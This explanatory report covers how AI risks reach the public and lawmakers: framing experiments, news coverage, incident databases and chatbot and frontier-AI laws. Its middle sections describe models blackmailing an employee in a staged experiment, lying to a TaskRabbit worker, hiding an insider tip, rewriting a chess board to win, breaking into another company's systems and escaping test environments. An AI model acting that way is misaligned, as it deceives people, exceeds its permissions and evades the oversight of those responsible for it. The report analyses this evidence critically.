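The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes some of the most detailed tests of how framing affects views of AI. Of the project's 8,255 participants in the United States, 7,867 took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. They read one of 32 short messages or no message, then rated statements about AI. The rest of the project consisted of interviews, focus groups and a pilot survey.

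| Message | Result, compared with reading nothing |
|---|---|
| People are involved at every stage of building and using AI | Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4% or 6%, depending on the version |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Agreement that AI is unbiased fell by 4% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Little change (1.8%) in the belief that biased generative AI causes harm |
| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | The same belief rose by 6.5% |
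| AI is a computer process that finds patterns in data | On its own, not enough to make people see that AI can be biased |

These effects are small, and participants answered immediately after reading. The institute published charts for only seven of the 32 messages. With a 5% significance threshold, one or two of the 32 would be expected to pass on any given question even if none worked, so the individual results need replication.

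The experiments provide limited evidence about responsibility and policy. Learning that humans are involved at every stage could make it easier to hold someone responsible, but none of the published charts measures whom people blame. The surveys also asked about support for policies such as independent audits and a right to sue AI companies, but the FrameWorks Institute gives no results for those questions. The institute nevertheless tells advocates in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) that framing AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. Its evidence comes from interviews in which people suggested regulation and greater transparency after reading messages about powerful companies. Some of those messages told them to hold corporations accountable, so they may have been repeating what they had read.

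Explaining how AI works can shift people's concern from one risk to another. When participants in interviews and focus groups read that AI has no awareness or consciousness, some who had feared that it might take over seemed reassured, and the conversation moved away from what the FrameWorks Institute calls "unrealized dystopian concerns". The institute counts this as a success because it wants people to think about bias and injustice. But a system doesn't need consciousness to work around a permission check or behave differently when it is being tested. A message that corrects a false belief about AI can therefore remove someone's reason for worrying about a risk that never depended on that belief. The evidence comes from conversations with small groups, so it shows that this effect is possible but not how large it is.

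### The blackmail experiment

Stories about models with bad intentions could have the opposite effect. The best-known example comes from an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. Each model played an assistant at a fictional company and had a goal to pursue. Emails it could read revealed that an employee who might block the goal was having an affair. In some runs, the model used this information to blackmail the employee.

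The experiment was about misalignment, a risk that is normally hard to explain in the abstract because people have to imagine a system that follows a goal in ways its developers would reject but gives no sign of this in routine use. Blackmail is easier to explain because anyone can understand the threat and the motive, and a reporter can tell the story in a sentence.

That sentence leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the risk. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary materials how much the scenario encouraged the result. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. The experiment shows that models can behave this way under those conditions, but not how often they would at a real company, where an assistant would usually have other options.

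Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, say the press often reports such research in lurid terms, with references to Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. They trace most closely how an earlier story, about a test before GPT-4's release, lost details as it was retold. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. The *New York Times* later told the story in an article headlined "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, or that the researcher did the browsing because the model could not.

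The language of intention also appears in the research that journalists cover. The blackmail study described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". A headline that attributes a motive to the model is therefore fairly faithful to the researchers' framing, even when it omits their caveats.

### Anecdotes and existence proofs

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Researchers had not counted how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously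 prompting the signs they hoped to see.

Similarly, they argue, a striking transcript can't establish that a model tends to scheme. Many studies lack a control condition, and some give the model two conflicting instructions and then treat either choice as meaningful. They suggest checking an experiment by keeping its structure and changing the story. Suppose a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would call it a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two, but the logic may be the same as in an experiment where a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down.

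They also object to words such as "pretend" and "willing". A model can play many roles, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed a wish to hurt anyone. This argument is good against claims about a model's true character but weaker as reassurance, because a model that plays a blackmailer while controlling a real email account can do real damage, whether or not it wants to.

The case for publishing vivid demonstrations is that obscure risks might otherwise go unnoticed until they cause harm. News coverage depends on events, so a staged demonstration gives reporters something to cover before any harm occurs. It also gives policymakers a concrete example and can show that a behaviour is possible. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, a model acted on an insider tip and then hid it. The researchers called this result an "existence proof" and declined to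 estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice.

Summerfield and colleagues agree that examples help readers assess potential harms for themselves and that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful, but they ask for each example to include how often the behaviour occurred and a clear account of the circumstances. They also accept some of the evidence for the risk, such as the finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games against a strong chess program.

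The disagreement is therefore mainly about what people can conclude from a demonstration. The blackmail experiment is good evidence that a model can pursue a goal by harmful means, but poor evidence of how often models will. News stories tend to merge these claims, which can mislead readers in opposite directions. Some will think that chatbots are already plotting against their users, while others may dismiss the whole subject when they learn how contrived the scenario was. Readers in either group may also come to expect misalignment to look like malice, although a model that behaves well only during tests could be polite whether or not it is being tested.

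Measurements from ordinary use can supply some of what the demonstrations lack. Anthropic, for example, monitored Mythos 5.1 during real work inside the company and produced a rate. This is better evidence of how a current model behaves than a demonstration involving a fictional affair, but much harder to turn into a news story.

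## How incident databases record some harms and miss others

Many news stories about AI failures end up in incident databases, and people count the entries to learn which harms are common. Researchers most often cite three databases. Human editors review contributors' submissions to the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, works similarly. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles.

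Their definitions differ, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

| Database | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss or crisis and causes harm or could do so |
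| OECD monitor | An event or series of events in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |

By mid-2026, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have become incidents. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's total is larger partly because it includes duplicates and "composite" articles, which describe a pattern rather than one event. Only 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the AI Incident Database's submissions, and most seem to have found the incidents by reading the news.

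Many people outside academia also use these records. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD monitor. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose in US securities filings, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an incident index for insurance. Harms that are missing from the databases are therefore likely to be missing from this work too.

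### Six filters between a harm and an entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm has to pass to enter an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to exist, survive and reach someone who reports it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

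A made-up citation in a court filing passes most of these easily. Opposing counsel looks up the case, the lawyer admits to using a chatbot, and the judge writes a public decision about it. Even so, many such cases never reach the general databases. Charlotin's database, which covers only these cases, has more entries than the AI Incident Database had in mid-2026 for all kinds of failure combined.

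Other failures go unrecorded because nobody discovers or discloses them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test with too few safeguards. According to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), developers then found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Automated monitoring catches only some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

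*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development, and that people who use AI at work without permission tend to hide it. Whether a disclosed incident enters a database then depends largely on the press. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news favour novel, emotional and human stories, and probably miss many technical incidents in which nobody dies.

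Moderate differences at each filter can produce a very large difference in the record. The probabilities below are made up, and the example leaves out two of the six filters for simplicity. Each probability applies only to harms that have passed the filters above it.

| Filter | Shocking reply that goes viral | Dependency that forms slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects the harm | 0.9 | 0.2 |
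| Somebody attributes it to AI | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Somebody discloses or reports it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A database captures the report | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Share that ends up in the database** | **58%** | **0.2%** |

If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 290 viral replies for every case of dependency, although no single filter passes viral replies at more than 8 times the rate of dependency cases. If dependency were 100 times as common, viral replies would still outnumber dependency cases in the database by about 3 to 1. Nobody knows the real probabilities, because estimating them would require knowing how many harms never reached a database.

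The filters can also favour harms to people other than a chatbot's own user. Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and found that most harmed people who were not using the system, such as the targets of deepfakes. Malicious use appeared in 198 incidents and hallucination in 56. Participants in the later Carnegie Mellon survey, by contrast, often named hallucination and rarely named malicious use. A deepfake is easier to report than a wrong answer that one user noticed and ignored, because it has an identifiable victim with good reason to complain.

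### What 1,331 incidents involving children leave out

The largest study of AI incidents involving children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, shows how incident records can miss harms that develop slowly. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported cases, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. About a third of the cases (447) involved sexualised depictions or sexual exploitation, while 79 involved addiction or compulsive use.

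Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of how common the harms are. Dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event. Sexual exploitation may still be more common or more serious, but the counts can't establish either.

Even when a slow harm is recorded, it may be classified as a different kind of harm. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI persona. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life and put the preceding relationship under the failure mode, as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design. That is a sensible way to code a death, but it means that the worst cases of dependency may not be counted as dependency, and milder cases may never reach a database.

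The study has other limits:

- Its sources are mostly in English, and the researchers did not code where incidents happened.
- Every case comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.
- Databases may record related events separately, so one product can generate many entries.
- Two coders often disagreed about failure modes. Their agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

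### Why a rising count may not mean more danger

Comparing one year with the next might seem safer than comparing different harms, but it raises another problem. A raw count combines three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded.

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations on a sensitive subject. Suppose exposure triples, each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the share of harms that reach a database doubles. The number of recorded harms then triples, even though the product has become safer.

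The share of harms recorded changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. More public attention to AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The second effect probably dominates, according to the paper. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count a death, the resulting lawsuit and the verdict as three incidents.

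Mengesha and colleagues try to separate danger from exposure by borrowing from epidemiology. They define a precise question and estimate total harm and exposure for two periods from the best public sources they can find. The databases give only a minimum for total harm. Each use has become more dangerous if harm grew faster than exposure, and safer if it grew more slowly, even if total harm rose.

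The main example is how often a chatbot encourages thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when US users seek support for those thoughts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual harms in the OECD entries, without duplicates and composite articles | 1 | 4 |
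| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |

The number of harms in the AI Incident Database grew at least 5,000-fold in a year, almost entirely because of two composite reports. One drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. A company that publishes figures about its users can therefore look far more dangerous there than one that doesn't.

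The researchers estimate that harm rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share of these conversations with a harmful reply fell from about 60% to 33%. They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each conversation is less dangerous. They are only moderately confident in this classification. When they simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, 59% of the results fell into that category, 10% showed growth in both exposure and danger per conversation, and the rest were too close to classify.

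Even moderate confidence may be too much. The estimate of harmful replies multiplies the number of conversations by the rate of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests. The apparent improvement per conversation therefore depends entirely on those tests and the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved in the same way. That assumption is particularly doubtful for apps built around fictional characters, which are popular with teenagers. The tests also used challenging conversations, so they may overstate how often ordinary ones go wrong. A harmful reply doesn't always lead to an injury, so the 4 million harmful replies can't be compared with the deaths in the news.

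Still, the exercise shows that a policymaker can learn little from the raw count. Depending on the source and the counting rule, the record for 2025 contains four harms, 77 incidents or more than 100,000 harms. Using this method, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their failed attempts.

### What mandatory reporting would correct

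A legal duty to report lets a harm be recorded even if no journalist takes an interest in it. The duty mainly affects whether harms are disclosed, and only those the law covers.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The definition excludes near misses. National authorities pass the reports to the European Commission, but the article does not require anyone to publish them.

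The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, left existing duties for general-purpose models in place. Developers of general-purpose models that the law considers a systemic risk must still report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

California's law applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues list four types of "critical safety incident":

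- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

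The fourth type matters most for less legible risks, because it requires no injury and covers behaviour that the press would have trouble finding. The law could therefore fill in the record where news-based databases are weakest. But the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a successful deception may never be reported.

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of these rules. California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The public has heard about recent incidents of this kind from researchers, government testers and the companies involved.

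Better reporting to officials won't necessarily improve the public databases either. California's law, as reproduced on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary, but the information in it must be anonymised and aggregated, and it must leave out trade secrets. An editor at the AI Incident Database could rarely use such a summary to write an entry about a particular event.

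New York has adopted California's definition, and Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, California officials recommended expanding incident reporting after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such rules would probably have covered the Hugging Face case.

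None of this would help much with slow harms to ordinary users. In the made-up example, if a law guaranteed disclosure of every case of dependency that someone had detected and attributed to AI, the share of cases recorded would rise from 0.2% to 2%. Recorded viral replies would still outnumber recorded cases of dependency by about 29 to 1. In practice, few cases of dependency would qualify as serious or critical incidents. For harms this private and diffuse, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems, rather than reports of individual incidents.

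## How public attention reaches lawmakers

News reports and incident records describe more AI failures than lawmakers have time to address in hearings and votes, so a problem has to get their attention before they debate what the law should say. Agenda-setting theory tries to explain which problems get that attention. In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new law becomes likely when three things coincide: a problem people have noticed, a solution somebody has already drafted, and a political mood that favours action. A focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time, can make people notice a problem overnight.

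Visible failures should produce more focusing events than hidden ones, because reporters have somebody to interview and something to show. But experts, companies and officials can bring lawmakers a problem that hasn't made the news. A focusing event may also achieve little if nobody has a bill ready.

### Who tweets first

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether members of the US Congress take up AI after the public does. Schiff used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of two successive Congresses, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff then used keyword lists to identify which tweets and articles discussed AI's ethics, economic promise or international competition.

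To find out who leads, Schiff used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each group's attention from the recent past of every group. For Congress, the equation is roughly

tweets by Congress this week = constant + effect of Congress's earlier tweets + effect of the public's earlier tweets + effect of earlier newspaper articles + error,

where "earlier" means the previous two weeks. The public and the newspaper have equations of the same form. If the public's earlier tweets improve the prediction for Congress, even after the equation has accounted for Congress's own past, then public attention leads congressional attention.

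Public attention led congressional attention, explaining about 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, while Congress had no comparable influence on the public. A simpler analysis, which compares public and congressional tweets within the same week, gives a better sense of the size of the relationship. The table shows how much more Congress tweeted when public tweets on the same subject rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly count usually varies.

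| Subject | Change in tweets by Congress | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the study detected no effect from public talk about ethics, and vector autoregression gave the same pattern. Such talk could still have had an effect, because the ethics estimate is compatible with anything from a 5% fall to a 31% rise, a range that includes the result for innovation. Members of Congress also tweeted about AI so rarely that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

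Over the three years, ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than public tweets probably explains most of the increase in Congress, perhaps academics, advocacy groups or the press.

The method can't establish that public attention caused anything, because the same scandal could draw a reaction from the public first and from Congress a week later. People who tweet with #AI are also a poor sample of non-experts, and a tweet from a member of Congress may not lead to legislation.

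An earlier study, *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019), gives another reason for caution. It applied the same method to tweets from 2013 and 2014 on 100 political topics. Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it, but they mainly followed their own party's supporters and, to a lesser extent, people who pay close attention to politics. There was little evidence that they followed the general public. People who tweet about AI presumably pay attention to it, so Schiff's "public" may be closer to these attentive citizens than to the average voter.

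### Stories and fact sheets

Researchers can test cause and effect by contacting lawmakers themselves. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office was randomly assigned one of six emails. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two gave only background on the think tank. One email in each pair emphasised ethics, and the other emphasised economic and technological competition. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error.

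The researchers counted clicks on the links, and registration and attendance for a webinar that December. Compared with the background emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective, and a later summary by Schiff and Schiff gives 30% for stories. Legislators responded to ethics as readily as to economics, regardless of party.

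Random assignment means the emails caused the difference in engagement. But clicking on a link takes almost no effort, and the experiment can't show whether any legislator sponsored a bill or changed a vote as a result. It also didn't compare visible failures with hidden ones. A story about a model that behaves well only in tests might get much less engagement than one about a wrongful arrest, since it has no victim. The result for expert information is more encouraging, because it suggests that legislators will look at a problem even without a story about it.

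Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more with both kinds of email. The extra staff and time probably matter more for risks that take longer to explain. California and New York, which passed the best-known state laws on catastrophic AI risk, both have full-time legislatures.

### From reported deaths to chatbot laws

California's rules on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, offer the best-documented route from a visible harm to a law.

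| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old in the Character.AI case, dies by suicide, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sues the company |
| January 2025 | State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduce SB 243 |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, dies by suicide after many conversations with ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | Padilla writes to every member of the legislature about chatbot safeguards after learning of Raine's case |
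| September 2025 | SB 243 passes by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate |
| October 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 243 but vetoes a stricter bill, AB 1064 |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 1119, known as Adam's Law |

The senators introduced SB 243 three months before Raine's death, so his death can't have prompted it. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that the bill drew more attention after his death and after news about internal Meta documents on "romantic" chatbot conversations with children. In Kingdon's terms, the bill was a solution that already existed when the event occurred.

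Setzer's death more likely prompted the bill. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Padilla's office, Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings. The office also cited "stories of disastrous outcomes" in the media as evidence of the danger.

SB 243 requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring at-risk users to crisis services. Companies must also tell minors that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep it from showing them sexual images. People injured by a violation can sue.

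Families were just as prominent in the campaign for the 2026 law. In a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), Buffy Wicks described "devastating stories from parents", and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called what happened to Raine "not an edge case" but a warning. Politicians have reason to emphasise families in press releases, so these statements are better evidence of how they argued for the law than of what persuaded them.

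Companies also influenced the law. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots early in the year, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped it after child-safety and civil-society groups objected to its content and to the attempt to bypass the legislature, but the bill, SB 1119, built on the measure's framework. Trade associations opposed the June version of the bill as too burdensome. OpenAI supported the bill by the time Newsom signed it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

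SB 1119 covers more than the failures that made the news. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Padilla, says the law requires risk assessments before a chatbot's release, independent audits, and default time limits that only a parent can change. Companies are also liable if they don't take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and against manipulative replies that foster reliance or isolate a child from friends and family. Two widely reported deaths seem to have helped get flattery and dependency addressed in the law, even though both are hard to notice.

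Framing probably also helped, by letting lawmakers treat an unfamiliar failure of language models as a consumer problem they already knew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a letter in which 42 state attorneys general called flattering and delusional output a "dark pattern". California law already used that term for interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose.

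The laws also reflect beliefs about how chatbots affect people. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its "anthropomorphic features" and requires regular reminders that it is software, on the assumption that users who remember this will be safer. But a teenager may know that a chatbot is software and still depend on it. The experiments by Chen and colleagues also give some reason to doubt the assumption, since their videos changed what people believed about language models much more than how they used them.

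Committee staff also gave lawmakers an account of how language models work. They wrote in their analysis that the models "do not fundamentally understand the text they are producing", which is close to one of Lin's six misconceptions. This oversimplification did not stop them from identifying a less obvious failure, since they also explained how training on human feedback can make a model flatter its users.

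Adults provide a rough comparison because they can suffer similar harms with less coverage. In Padilla's 2025 press release, the bioethicist Jodi Halpern mentioned reports of deaths among older people with cognitive impairment and serious harm to people with delusional disorders. SB 243's suicide procedure covers users of any age, but SB 1119 concentrates on children. This difference is consistent with publicity driving legislation, but also with lawmakers thinking that children need more protection and adults should have more freedom.

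Publicity didn't guarantee that a bill became law. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom vetoed it the same season he signed SB 243, when both deaths were already well known, though he promised to work on another bill the next year.

### Laws about disasters few voters have seen

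Lawmakers sometimes act on failures that voters cannot see, as California did with SB 53. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, about two weeks before SB 243. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as those where a frontier model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These include expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties on the largest developers.

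The campaign for SB 53 involved few bereaved families. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its sponsors included the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024 and then asked a group of academics for advice, which informed SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, and prominent AI researchers backed it. Both bills advanced through the work of experts and advocates, although polls showing broad support for safety rules may have made it easier for legislators to agree.

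The same people sometimes worked on both kinds of law. Encode, for example, supported SB 1119 and urged lawmakers to make it stronger.

In 2026, the federal government went further than either state. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

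Export controls exist mainly to protect national security, so officials were presumably worried more about what the models could do in the wrong hands than about errors users had complained of. It is hard to tell who pressed for these actions. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The best-known appeals from inside the industry came later, including a July letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees and a September call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

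| Law or action | Main failures it addresses | Had many voters seen or heard of cases? | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Chatbots that mishandle talk of suicide or show minors sexual material | Yes | Bereaved parents, child-safety advocates |
| SB 1119 | The same, plus flattery and dependency among children | Yes for the deaths, less so for dependency | Parents and child-safety advocates, later with OpenAI's support |
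| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, loss of control | Few, when the laws passed | AI-safety groups and researchers, and Anthropic for SB 53 |
| Federal actions of 2026 | Capabilities of the most advanced models | Few | Officials, with any outside pressure hard to trace |

The laws also differ in how strict they are, which a count of them doesn't show. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans, follow them, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1119, it requires no independent audits and gives injured members of the public no new right to sue. This difference is some evidence that visible harms lead to stricter rules. However, it is much easier to write a rule for a known problem, such as how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager, than for a disaster that hasn't happened. The federal actions are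 also evidence against a general pattern, since forcing a company to withdraw a model is harsher than anything in the chatbot laws.

The campaigns also depend on different witnesses. Parents can tell a committee what happened to their child without help from the company. But many of the best-informed witnesses on risks inside unreleased models work for the companies that make them. Lawmakers are therefore more likely to hear self-interested advice, and opponents have an easy objection. When Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, the presidential adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

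Less legible risks can have focusing events too. California officials recommended expanding incident reporting after the Hugging Face break-in and other escapes from test environments. As with SB 243, a law already existed or was under way, and the event then created pressure for more.

### The November 2026 midterms

The congressional elections tested how much voters care about AI compared with other issues. AI was newly prominent, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can easily picture all three. The concerns about jobs and electricity bills are also about how the AI industry affects people who may never use a chatbot, so "visible errors" is too narrow a description of what gets political attention.

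According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes in the 2026 midterms outside some local races and ballot measures. But in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Both could be right, because politicians may act on an issue that they think could lose them votes next time.

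Campaign groups that favour AI safety did well in the election, while the industry's groups did poorly, according to Transformer. This is weak evidence that voters care about less legible risks, because Democrats won both houses by wide margins and a group that backed winning candidates would look successful whatever its cause. Still, a legislator who wins with a safety group's support may work on catastrophic risk even if constituents based their votes on electricity bills. In Transformer's view, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

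### What the Environmental Protection Agency found in 1987

Nobody has ranked AI risks and compared the ranking with what governments spend on each. The US Environmental Protection Agency did something similar for pollution in its report *Unfinished Business*. Lee Thomas, the agency's head, asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. Over nine months, they judged each problem's cancer risk, other health risks, ecological damage and effects on things such as buildings and visibility. They had less data than they hoped for, so the rankings rest heavily on judgement.

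Morgenstern (1987), who directed the EPA's policy analysis office, reports in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". A table in the paper compares the staff's rankings with national polls from 1984 to 1986.

| Problem | Staff's estimate of risk | Public concern | EPA effort |
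|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Pesticide residues on food | High | Medium | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology, low for health | Low | Low |

Frederick Allen, who served on the task force, tried to explain the gap in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The public had less information, but it also cared about the qualities of a risk that Slovic described, which the staff had deliberately left out. The risk from a leaking waste dump is involuntary and has an obvious culprit, whereas indoor air pollution comes from many familiar sources. People's concern also extended beyond their own health. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a very serious problem, though only 16% thought toxic waste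 was close enough to threaten their own health.

Public concern reached the EPA largely through Congress. The agency administered nine major statutes, some with detailed deadlines, but had no clear authority over indoor air. Morgenstern complains that Congress held it accountable for every missed goal and didn't accept more important work as an excuse. A burst of public concern can therefore direct an agency's work for years after the concern fades, because lawmakers have turned it into legal requirements. The same could happen with AI. California's attorney general will have to oversee audits and incident reports for children's chatbots, even if the office comes to think that another AI risk deserves the time.

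Morgenstern did not conclude that the EPA's priorities were simply wrong. Some risks, such as industrial water pollution, looked low because the agency had spent years controlling them, and cutting that work might raise them again. The study also left out the cost of reducing each risk. The priority given to hazardous waste was harder to defend this way, since its risks appeared low even without a long history of spending.

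The comparison with AI is imperfect because the EPA had one budget and a fixed list of problems, while responsibility for AI is spread across many agencies, states and companies. But the study shows that public concern can pull official priorities away from expert estimates of risk, even inside an agency full of experts.

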